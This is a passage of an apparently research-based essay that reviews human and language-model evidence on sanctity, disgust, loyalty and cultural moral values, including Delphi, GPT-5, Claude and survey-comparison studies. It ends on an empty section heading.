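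An act breaches sanctity if it treats as ordinary or dirty something that people ought to keep pure or set apart. A harm leaves somebody worse off, for example through pain, loss or fear. A pickpocket harms a tourist without defiling anything, while a man who secretly spits on a stranger's grave defiles it without harming anyone, assuming the dead can't be harmed. To tell whether an objection is about sanctity or harm, one can remove the harm from the case and see whether the objection remains.

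This test is harder to apply to religious objections. Someone who believes alcohol pollutes the soul sees damage where a secular observer sees none. Her objection to drinking is about harm if damage to a soul counts as harm, and about sanctity if it doesn't.

### Harm as the rival explanation

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein would count a violation of sanctity as a kind of harm. In their theory, called dyadic morality, people compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The better the act fits the template, the more wrong it seems. The person judging only has to perceive the harm. A man who condemns pornography may picture broken marriages, corrupted children or an injured God, and Gray and Schein's experiments suggest that people perceive such victims immediately instead of inventing them later to justify their judgment.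 If they are right, "sanctity" names a group of harms that secular researchers tend to overlook.

Both sides can agree that disgust matters, but they disagree about how it affects moral judgment. For Gray and Schein, disgust makes an act look more harmful, and the apparent harm makes it look wrong. For Haidt, disgust leads directly to the judgment, and people look for a harm afterwards if asked for a reason.

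### Taboos that hurt nobody

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) used stories about acts meant to be offensive but harmless. They told the stories to 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in Brazil and the United States. In one story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family, who have heard that dog meat is delicious, cook and eat it. In another, someone cleans a toilet with a flag. The flag story may test loyalty as much as sanctity.

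Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong. Their feelings about an act predicted their judgment of it better than their beliefs about whether it was harmful. Haidt later pointed out that social class made much more difference than country.

The students presumably found the thought of eating a pet as revolting as anyone else did, so disgust alone is not enough to make people condemn an act. They also need a moral outlook in which an act can be wrong because it is revolting or disrespectful.

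In Haidt's study, participants ran out of reasons for condemning a brother and sister who slept together but kept their verdict, which he called "moral dumbfounding." This is strong evidence against Gray and Schein's harm theory only if participants believed the story's assurances that no one was harmed, and they may not have. Siblings who sleep together might well regret it, whatever the interviewer says, and a family that eats its dog might treat the next one carelessly. Stronger evidence against the theory would be people who say, when asked, that they see no harm of any kind and condemn the act anyway.

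The link between feeling and moral judgment in the 1993 study is not decisive either. Someone may be bothered by the idea of eating a dog because she already thinks it is wrong.

### How far disgust drives people's judgements

Experimenters can avoid this problem by causing disgust with something unrelated to the case, such as a bad smell or a bitter drink. Psychologists call this incidental disgust. Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment is a well-known example.

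The effect is tiny. In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies. They found an effect of *d* = 0.11, where *d* is the difference between the average judgements of the disgusted and the other participants, divided by the spread of judgements within the groups. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, where 50% means no effect. Disgusting tastes and smells had the largest effect. Positive results are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, *d* fell to −0.01. They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because other features of the experiments could have produced some of it.

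*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two further samples with 1,412 people in total. Disgust did not directly make their moral judgements harsher, and their sensitivity to their own bodily states made no detectable difference. If a moral judgement were partly a sensation in the stomach, people who notice such sensations easily should have shown the effect most clearly.

These results remove much of the support that the hypnosis experiment seemed to give sentimentalism, but they don't show that disgust is irrelevant. People may discount a smell because they can tell it is unrelated to the case, but they have no such reason to discount disgust at the act itself. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment? (2025)* also reports conflicting findings on whether easily disgusted people judge more harshly and whether wrongdoing can itself evoke disgust. Some researchers whom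 Landy and Piazza cite in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* think disgust plays a part only when a wrong involves something revolting anyway, such as gore or deviant sex.

If people condemn the dog dinner mainly because it disgusts them, a system without disgust should judge it far more mildly than most people do, because the story leaves little else to object to. The less disgust contributes to people's judgment, the smaller that difference should be.

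### How models judge the dog dinner

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports an early test of Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. The researchers gave Delphi Haidt's five stories. Its answers to questionnaires had put personal autonomy above community and divinity, and people with those priorities seldom condemn the acts in the stories. The researchers therefore expected Delphi not to condemn them either, but its answers condemned all five.

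But Delphi also condemned 11 of 16 acts that were merely odd, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these acts 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi may therefore have condemned the dog dinner because it was strange. Its answers about holiness were erratic too. It scored 10 out of 10 for agreement with the claim that an action in accordance with the scriptures can never be wrong, but 3.5 for the same claim about religious traditions.

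Delphi is now only of historical interest. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless taboo acts of this kind. The models' verdicts resembled people's but were slightly milder, and the models were less inclined to say that someone should prevent the acts. How wrong they rated an act depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful. Haidt and colleagues found the same pattern in people, and the ChatGPT study concludes that it can arise from language alone.

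The difference was slight and people vary widely, so the milder verdicts aren't evidence that disgust is missing. Students at elite universities in 1993 were also lenient, though they felt disgust normally.

The finding about bother and harm is less secure. All the stories were written to be harmless, and if a model rates them all near zero for harm, those ratings can't predict anything. "Bothersome" is also close in meaning to "wrong", so a model could link the two ratings through the words alone. The dog story has also been in the psychological literature for over thirty years, along with a description of how people respond to it. New taboos that vary in how harmful they are would make a better test.

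The study then tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, where it could act on requests as well as comment on them. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped make them possible when a user asked directly. In a control scenario where the user had openly malicious intentions, it always refused.

GPT-5 thus fails one of the conditions for a stable disposition, that a model should not help with what it condemns. More charitably, GPT-5 may be behaving as some people would. A butcher who thinks it wrong to eat a pet might still tell a dog's owner how to cut it up, because the dog was the owner's and can no longer suffer. Researchers would have to give people the same requests to know whether GPT-5 is unusually compliant. Still, the contrast with the control scenario suggests that GPT-5's refusals depend on harm and malice, even if its judgments about what is wrong depend on something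 else. This difference could come from its developers' rules about refusals, which mostly concern harm.

### Adding disgust to a model

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the incidental-disgust experiment on open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They induced disgust either by prompting the model to simulate the feeling or by steering it with a direction for disgust, much as Yu and colleagues had steered models with a direction for sanctity.

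The models then judged short descriptions of cruelty, cheating and breaches of sanctity, including one of a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. They rated their agreement with five statements about each act from 1 to 5. The condemnation score was the average for "wrong" and "deserves punishment", and the harm score was the average for harm and bad consequences. The fifth statement was "I would engage in this behavior."

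Both methods raised condemnation. With and without disgust, the models also condemned acts more when they rated them as more harmful. Harm ratings predicted nothing in the dead-dog study, but that study used a different set of acts. Suppose a model gives every act of cruelty a 5 for harm and a 5 for condemnation, and gives three harmless taboos a 1 for harm and a 2, 3 and 4 for condemnation. Harm and condemnation are then closely correlated across all the acts, even though harm explains none of the differences in condemnation among the taboos. Tak and colleagues mixed cruelty with taboos, so their correlation is compatible with either theory of sanctity.

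The change under disgust is more informative. One can write a model's condemnation of an act roughly as

*C* = *a* + *bH*

where *H* is the harm score, *b* is how strongly condemnation depends on harm, and *a* is the part that doesn't depend on it. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.7, so that an act with a harm score of 2 gets a condemnation score of 2.4, and disgust then raises this to 3.1. If Gray and Schein's theory holds for the model, disgust should have made the act look more harmful, with *H* rising from 2 to 3. If disgust works directly, *H* stays at 2 and *a* rises to 1.7. Both routes lead to 3.1.

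Tak and colleagues describe condemnation as rising overall while depending on harm in the same way, which sounds more like a rise in *a*. But their planned comparisons didn't test whether disgust changed the harm scores, so they can't rule out that disgust raised condemnation by raising those scores. They also didn't plan a separate comparison for sanctity, where disgust should matter most.

Some of the rise may not be specific to disgust. When Tak and colleagues steered models towards anger, those that reasoned before answering tended to recommend more blame and punishment in legal cases. Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant stories, even without any mention of the model's feelings, made small models judge other people's everyday behaviour more harshly, though the effect was less consistent on longer dilemmas from Reddit.

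The experiment's success is also odd, because disgust reliably raised condemnation in these models, while in people the effect all but disappears after correction for publication bias. The models may have learned from their training text what people believe disgust does, or what psychologists were publishing before 2015. Tak and colleagues suspect something similar happens when they induce an emotion by prompt, because the models then reason calmly about how somebody with that emotion ought to choose. Steering changed the tone of the reasoning itself, which is closer to how a mood works. But people might react as the models did to a strong enough smell, since nobody knows how strong a smell would have to be to match a given amount of steering.

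### Whether such a state would count as disgust

Some philosophers identify an emotion by its causes and effects. By that standard, whether a state counts as disgust depends on what triggers it, how it affects other judgements and how strongly it resists argument.

The evidence so far concerns the spillover and is mixed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Disgusted people refuse unfair offers more often than others, and most of the models showed the same pattern. Tak and colleagues warn that this game is so widely studied that the result may have been in the models' training data.

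The results for prices were less favorable. Disgust makes people offer less for an object they might buy and accept less for one they own. The table shows the average prices a small Qwen model generated for everyday objects such as a mug or a notebook.

| Condition | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No disgust | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Disgust by prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Disgust by steering | $4.12 | $10.14 |

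The prompt lowered both prices, as disgust does in people. Steering lowered the selling price but raised the buying price. Even without disgust, the model's buying price for an object was higher than its selling price, which is the reverse of what people do, so these shifts are weak evidence. They still suggest that the direction Tak and colleagues call disgust has only some of the effects of disgust.

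The researchers induced the state themselves, so they have not tested what triggers it. They could measure how active the direction is while a model reads about the dog dinner, and then subtract it. If the model then condemned the dinner less but a pickpocket just as much, the state would be part of how it ordinarily judges sanctity. To test whether the state resists argument, they could describe the chocolate shaped like dog faeces, remind the model several times that it is only chocolate, and measure how quickly the activity fades.

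A model that passed all these tests would weaken the claim that systems trained on text lack the response that sanctity calls for. The claim would be much weaker for anyone who defines disgust by its role, but hardly weaker for anyone who defines it by how it feels. Current results fall well short of passing. They also have little bearing on holiness, because people can revere a scroll or keep a fast without feeling disgust.

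### Values that people refuse to trade

Holiness shows itself partly in what people will not sell. Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to give it up for money or convenience, whether or not it has anything to do with religion. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, tested how four models handle such values, using an experiment that Hanselmann and Tanner had designed for people. It contains three kinds of choice:

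- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as workers' safety against profit.
- A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. A chief executive, for example, can afford either a safer factory or a cleaner one.
- A routine trade-off involves only secular values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute.

People find tragic trade-offs the hardest and taboo ones the easiest, since refusing to sell a sacred value takes little thought. In April 2025, the researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 through the experiment 15 times each. The models rated the difficulty of each choice after making it.

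| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Chose option 1 | Undecided | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

The models always protected the sacred value in the taboo cases and rated those cases by far the easiest, so they were sensitive to the difference between sacred and secular values. Unlike people, they rated routine choices about as hard as tragic ones, with no significant difference. GPT-4o ranked the three kinds of choice in the same order as people in 13 of its 15 runs, but Claude did so in only one, because it usually found the routine choices harder than the tragic ones.

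In the tragic cases, people split about evenly between the options. The models rated these cases as hard, then chose the same option in 87% of runs. They chose safety at work over less pollution, and flood prevention over vocational training. Hubbard says in the Ash Center's *Crocodile tears, Can the ethical-moral intelligence of AI models be trusted?* that this suggests a hidden hierarchy of values. In the Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, Kidd compares the models to a politician who pretends to agonise and then does the predictable thing.

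That judgment is too harsh. People split evenly because they differ from one another, but a single person who answered 15 times might choose safety every time and still find each choice painful. The agreement between models from four companies is stronger evidence, and it suggests that they share a priority for immediate threats to human life. But the models' preferences in the tragic cases were less firm than a count of their choices suggests. They answered on a scale where 1 was the firmest choice of option 1 and the midpoint was apparently 4, and they averaged 2.65 in the tragic cases and 1.48 in the taboo ones.

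The order of the options may have contributed too. Across all three kinds of trade-off, the models chose option 2 in only 5 of 180 cases. If option 1 always came first, as it did in the factory example, some of the uniformity could come from a tendency to pick the first option. Running every scenario in both orders would show whether it did.

Protecting workers also prevents harm, so the taboo cases can't show whether a model would protect something merely because it is holy. A closer test would ask the model about a town council that gets an offer for an old cemetery, first from a supermarket and then from a hospital with nowhere else to build. The supermarket's offer would be a taboo trade-off and the hospital's a tragic one. A model would be treating the cemetery as more than land if it rejected the supermarket's offer even with no living relatives to be hurt, and was less decisive about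 the hospital's.

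## Loyalty without belonging to a group

A visitor from another country can respect an old cemetery as holy ground, but loyalty depends on whose dead are buried there. A family that fights to save its grandparents' graves, but wouldn't fight for graves in the next town, is loyal to its own dead. A language model has no family or hometown, so it isn't obvious what it could be loyal to.

### What loyalty is

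The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes loyalty as a disposition to stand by an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when doing so requires sacrifice. People are loyal only to what they regard as theirs, such as their friends or their country, so loyalty is partiality to a person or group because it is one's own. The entry treats conduct as a better test of loyalty than strength of feeling, since a lawyer can be loyal to a client without liking him. A model's lack of feelings therefore doesn't settle whether it could be loyal.

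Philosophers disagree about whether loyalty is good, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Loyalty and Loyalties* sorts them into enthusiasts and sceptics. Josiah Royce, an enthusiast, defined loyalty in 1908 as a person's thoroughgoing devotion to a cause, though he linked the cause to a community. Andrew Oldenquist held that "all morality is tribal morality", meaning that people treat each other as equals only within communities that their loyalties define. Simon Keller, a sceptic, argues that people avoid examining loyalties they never chose, such as patriotism, and explain away whatever counts against them. If Keller is right, giving loyalty little weight may be an advantage in a model.

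Loyalty differs from obedience, though the two are easy to confuse. A guard may obey a regime he hates, and a loyal opposition criticises the government because it wants the country to do well. This difference matters here because Yu and colleagues found the two values barely separated inside their models. Loyalty also differs from benevolence to whoever is nearby. The Good Samaritan helped a stranger he found by the road, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rescued man owed him gratitude but no loyalty. Keeping a contract is also different from loyalty. An accountant who guards her firm's secrets because she signed an agreement, and would do the same for any other firm on the same terms, is reliable but not loyal.

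A system with no group of its own could know that other people have ties, understand the reasons those ties give them, or have a tie itself. The table applies each possibility to the employee from the loyalty vignette who jokes with competitors about his company, and to an employee who discovers that a colleague is committing fraud.

| What the model represents | The joke to competitors | The fraud |
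|---|---|---|
| That others have ties | It predicts that his colleagues will be angry | It predicts that she will hesitate, especially if the culprit is a friend |
| The reasons ties give | It explains why the same joke would be harmless in the company canteen, or from an outsider | It sees why she might raise the matter inside the company first, and when that is no longer enough |
| A tie of its own | It holds back such a joke about its own group, even at a cost | It is reluctant to expose one of its own |

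Like a well-informed outsider, a language model could know about the ties within a group and understand the reasons those ties give members to act. It would need to belong to a group only to have such a tie itself. The evidence for that would be that it keeps favoring the group even when doing so requires sacrifice.

### Sentences about "us" and "them"

Models write more warmly about "us" than about "them". *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models, most of them now very old. Each model wrote 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could complete a sentence given only those opening words, 52 were more positive about "us" and 50 were more negative about "them".

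The difference is measured in odds. Suppose 30% of the "They are" sentences are positive. If the odds of a positive sentence are 93% higher for "We are", about 45% of the "We are" sentences are positive.

| Source of the sentences | Higher odds that "We are" is positive | Higher odds that "They are" is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Models continuing the bare phrase | 93% | 115% |
| Human text from the web | 68% | 70% |
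| Three model families before training on partisan tweets | 86% | 83% |
| The same families afterwards | 361% | 550% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in those conversations | 86% | 158% |

Language models probably copy this favouritism from their training text. One version of GPT-2 wrote "We are a group of talented young people", continuing a sentence as a person or company might, though it was not part of such a group. A small GPT-2 wrote about "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on tweets by Republicans, and called people "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on tweets by Democrats. The "we" in these sentences comes from the people who wrote the training text. When Hu and colleagues removed the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the tweets, the bias fell to roughly its original level or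 below.

People also pick up partiality from the talk around them, so learning it from other people's language doesn't rule out loyalty. But a model gives up nothing by writing a warm sentence about "us", so the test doesn't show whether it would give anything up for the group. The finding that post-training on human preferences tends to reduce this bias is therefore weak evidence that such training reduces loyalty.

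### Teams that a model can leave

In a later experiment, reported in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put copies of a model into two arbitrarily named teams and had them share out points for ten rounds. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests with three Claude models. When a model had to divide ten points between a teammate and an outsider, the team label alone usually produced strong favouritism. When the model could also keep points for itself, the median effect of the label fell from about six points to about two among the models that had clearly favoured teammates.

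Their team's earlier behavior mattered more to how the models acted. Chen wrote different ten-round histories and measured how many more points each model then gave to a teammate than to an outsider.

| Model | Each team had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | The model's own team had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
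| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that the models conform to the behaviour they have observed and have no fixed disposition to favour their own side. A model that favours outsiders as soon as its teammates do so isn't partial to its team, although following the team's customs could be called a form of loyalty. Opus 5.5 was an exception, as it copied generosity towards the other team but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

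Some results look more like loyalty. When offered a free change of team, eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted and six more accepted at most 10% of the time, even if the other team was richer. But their explanations were mostly that their teammates had returned their support, which sounds closer to gratitude or a good bargain. Also, 93% of GPT-4o agents left when the richest team invited them, though hardly any agents based on several stronger models did.

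Chen also had one team exclude, blame and rob another for five rounds while a neutral third team stood by. None of the GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents in the victimised team said they would leave, but when they could leave by giving up three of their ten points, all of them did. Many people would leave too, since ten rounds in a team with a random name give little reason to stay. The experiment doesn't show that a model could never form a tie, but it does show that neither favouritism nor a statement of allegiance is good evidence of one.

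The most plausible group for a model to be loyal to might be other models, or other copies of itself. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites research by Laurito and colleagues in which language models favoured communications written by language models, but a preference for a familiar style could explain this. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates group membership from style by giving models false information about their partners' model family. The effect on cooperation followed the label in the prompt, which suggests that the models were responding to a description of group membership, whether or not it was true.

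### Fairness against loyalty in people

Whistleblowing is a better test of loyalty than sharing points because it requires a person to act against someone close to her. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 83 people how likely they were to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to fatally stabbing someone. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to report averaged 5.32 for strangers and 4.27 for relatives.

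People who preferred fairness to loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variation). Neither their fairness score nor their loyalty score reliably predicted anything on its own. Jung and colleagues tried to predict models' advice on loyalty from the loyalty score alone, so they might have done better with the difference between the two scores.

To test cause and effect, Waytz and colleagues had 142 other people write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who praised justice were more willing to report a relative (4.44 against 3.56), but the essays made hardly any difference for strangers (5.48 against 5.37). A second sample of 151 people showed a similar, somewhat weaker effect. Loyalty therefore matters much more for the employee who discovers fraud if the culprit is her friend than if he is a manager she has never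 met.

The researchers also tried to observe real reporting. After writing an essay on fairness or loyalty among online workers, 157 people saw another worker's careless work and said whether he had broken the rules and should lose access to future studies. The fairness group was harsher, scoring 4.36 against the loyalty group's 3.72. The careless worker was a stranger, and participants lost nothing by reporting him, so this result shows less about close ties than the essays on relatives do.

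Reporting wrongdoing can also be an act of loyalty. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often weigh one loyalty against another, such as loyalty to a small group against loyalty to a larger group that contains it. An accountant who exposes fraud in her department may do so for the sake of the whole company. A model that advises her to report the fraud doesn't necessarily give loyalty a low weight, and the reasons it gives would show whether it does.

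People seem to underestimate how much loyalty influences decisions about whistleblowing. In a later study by the same three psychologists, described in the Chicago Booth Review, loyalty and concern for others were the factors most closely tied to whistleblowing, but participants predicted that features of the organisation would matter more. If people also leave loyalty out when they write about such decisions, training text will reflect its influence less than their behaviour would.

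### What models say about reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, on similar cases. In each case, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. Each model answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

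On average, the models judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases and answered that they would report about as often. But they predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when they were closer to the culprit. The models also gave different reasons depending on the question. In a case where a best friend burgled a house, o3-mini answered that people may keep quiet because they are torn by loyalty and the thought of betrayal. When asked what was right, it answered that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act.

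The models therefore represented other people's ties and could name the reasons those ties give, but those reasons had little effect on their own verdicts. The accuracy of their predictions is less clear. They correlated strongly with four annotators' answers on 80 of the cases, but the annotators judged whether one should report the crime, not whether people would. Models may also portray people's motives as better than they are. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had models play physicians who learn that one colleague has billed an insurer for treatment he never gave and that another colleague has found out. The models' answers contained too little malice and too much virtue.

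A model's statement that it would report a friend is also hard to interpret, since it has no friends. The statement may express a judgement about what anybody should do, which would explain why the model's own decisions so closely resembled its judgements of what is right.

### Whether honesty training lowers loyalty

Kirgis conjectures that honesty training makes models lenient about disloyalty. This fits the study MINT Lab cites, in which models nearly always chose truth over loyalty, but models that give loyalty little weight for some other reason would make the same choices.

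The vignettes raise a difficulty for the conjecture. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year may well be telling the truth, but he could be loyal without lying, just by keeping quiet. So training a model not to deceive gives it no reason to excuse him. For the conjecture to work, the training would have to teach something broader, such as a general approval of candour. Likewise, the witness to a burglary deceives nobody by staying silent unless someone asks her. The reasons o3-mini gave for reporting the burglar were danger to others, property and justice, and care and fairness are enough to produce that answer.

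The differences between companies also don't clearly support the conjecture. If honesty training were the main cause, the models with the strictest standards of honesty should judge disloyalty most mildly. Claude stood out for honesty in the comparison The Decoder described, but OpenAI's models gave the especially low loyalty ratings in Kirgis's data. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the two studies used different generations of models.

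Two other studies are relevant but don't answer the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared versions of the open model OLMo with different kinds of post-training. The gap between what a model called right and what it predicted people would do varied between versions. None was a base model, so the comparison can't show the overall effect of post-training. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested six models in nine languages, with control cases that included loyalty conflicts, private deception and unfair division. The models' verdicts on these controls varied less between languages than their verdicts on ambiguous cases involving institutions. This could be because post-training imposes the same priority in every language, or because a moral view is already common across the languages.

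A direct test would vary whether the disloyal act involves telling the truth, lying, or neither. In one version, an employee tells competitors true stories about his company's bad year. In another, he invents the stories. In a third, he tells them nothing about the company and spends his free afternoons helping one of them move offices. People would first have to rate the three acts as equally disloyal and say how wrong each one is. If honesty training is the cause, models should be more lenient than people only about the true stories. If they are just as lenient about helping with the move, Kirgis would need another explanation.

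### An assistant and its developer

A chatbot has a lasting connection to the company that made it. If Claude keeps following the principles in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution when users press it to abandon them, that could look like loyalty to the company.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think people can be loyal only to persons and groups, so they would call a model's commitment to principles integrity instead. Royce's wider definition of loyalty would allow devotion to a cause. The closest human parallel may be a lawyer whose commitment to a client comes from her professional role rather than from affection. But she chose her profession and can resign from it, while a model acquired its role through training.

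The entry also cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who remarks that a guard dog distracted by a burglar's steak hasn't betrayed its owner; it was inadequately trained. Developers would probably say something similar about a model that a user persuades to abandon its principles. If abandoning them isn't betrayal, then the model isn't loyal in the full sense when it keeps them.

Researchers could test for partiality by replacing Anthropic's name in the principles with a competitor's and changing nothing else. If Claude followed them just as firmly, it would be attached to the principles or to the role of assistant, not to the company. Researchers could also ask Claude for jokes about each company's bad year. If it went easy only on Anthropic, that would show partiality to its maker, though this could still come from training and require no sacrifice from the model. A user who wanted a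 fair comparison of the two companies would have good reason to object.

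## How well models estimate the values of different cultures

A chatbot can answer moral questions more like an American than like an Egyptian. Whether that is a cultural bias depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks in Arabic whether drinking alcohol is wrong wants the model's own answer, while a question about what Egyptians think of drinking calls for an estimate that can be checked against a survey.

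A model's own answers are culturally biased if they resemble one culture's values much more than others'. This doesn't make them mistaken, and a user in Cairo may want an outsider's view. Its estimates of different societies' values are biased if they are less accurate for some societies than for others, or err in a consistent direction. A model can have one bias without the other. Similarly, a Danish atheist who has followed the Egyptian press for years may disagree with most Egyptians about alcohol and still know roughly how many of them disapprove of it.

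### What models answer in different languages

Early GPT models leaned towards Western values by default. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists several studies of this WEIRD bias, including one in which GPT-3.5's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay. Most such studies asked their questions in English. A model might answer differently in Arabic or Japanese, because it learned those languages from what their speakers wrote.

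*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave the MFQ-2, a moral foundations questionnaire, to four models in eight languages, 100 times in each. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports that these answers varied substantially between languages, which suggests that some models impose English-centred norms. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used an older moral foundations questionnaire in six languages. Scores for care were high in most of the languages, while scores for the other foundations varied a good deal.

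The language of a question therefore changes a model's answers, but not necessarily towards the views of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 kinds of behaviour are, from dodging fares to abortion, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the wording and languages of two large surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. For countries with several languages they took a weighted average, so Canada's score is about 77% the model's English answers and 23% its French ones. They then measured how far apart each pair of countries was:

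*d* = √( (1/*n*) Σ (*v*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)² )

where *v*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ are the two countries' ratings of behaviour *i*, and *n* is the number of behaviours. They calculated these distances once from people's answers and once from the model's.

In the model's answers, WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world than they really are. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Suppose people rate divorce at 8 in a Western country and 4 in a non-Western one, while the model answers 8 in the first country's language and 7 in the second's. The distance shrinks from 4 to 1, and all of the error is in the estimate for the non-Western country.

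Most of the shrinkage came from homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers in every language clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the error. One passage describes the model as stricter than people outside WEIRD countries, but answers in the WEIRD range should be more permissive, because people in WEIRD countries accept these behaviours more. On bribery and tax cheating, the model was stricter than people almost everywhere. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

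Part of the convergence follows from the method. The World Values Survey interviewed 86% of its Kenyan respondents in English, so most of the model's score for Kenya comes from the same English answers that make up Britain's. The scores for Spain and Guatemala are almost identical for the same reason. This makes the method weak at measuring what the model has learned about Kenyans, but it reflects what users get. Someone in Nairobi who writes in English without mentioning Kenya will probably get much the same answers as someone in Leeds.

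### Playing a person from another country

A model asked to answer as a Kenyan responds in the first person but has to rely on what its training data contains about Kenyans. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open models fill in the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, 50 times for each country. He concludes that models understate the moral differences between cultures and represent Western cultures better than others. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave similar loyalty and authority scores for all the countries, although people's own scores vary widely between countries.

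His own figures support only part of this. Mistral 7B gave significantly different answers for different countries on only two of the 36 statements, but three of the six models did so on at least 32. The distance between the models' answers and people's averaged 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones, so Europe had no advantage. Japan was the furthest off, at 2.97. (Münker calls these average differences, but one of them is 4.79, and two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. They may be totals over several foundations.)

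Five of the six models were furthest from people in Japan. Mistral 7B was closest to people in Japan and furthest from people in Egypt. This pattern would make sense if most of the models gave fairly high ratings whatever the country, Mistral 7B gave low ones, and Egyptians agreed with the statements more readily than Japanese people did. In that case, a model could come close to Nigerians' scores merely because it tends to agree with moral statements.

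*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the form of the request matters. The study put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four newer models, using 13 country-language pairings. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to those of people in the country, compared with its answers in English with no country mentioned. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

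| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| The user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as a person from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how a person from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Language alone barely helped, and it made the match worse for three of the models. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role-play. Role-play can therefore understate how well a model can estimate a culture's values.

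The gains look small partly because of how Wedgwood and colleagues measured them. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the average gap from 0.343 to 0.270, where 0 is a perfect match. But the model gave only one answer to each question, and people within any country disagree. If 60% of Jordanians say yes to a question and 40% say no, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.4.

Predictions improved most for Jordan, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had some of the largest improvements, presumably because the models' default answers were so far from those of people there. Predictions improved a good deal on religiosity and gender roles, and much less on trust in institutions and democracy. If values tied to religion were especially hard to learn from text, one would expect the opposite.

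### Estimates for 48 countries

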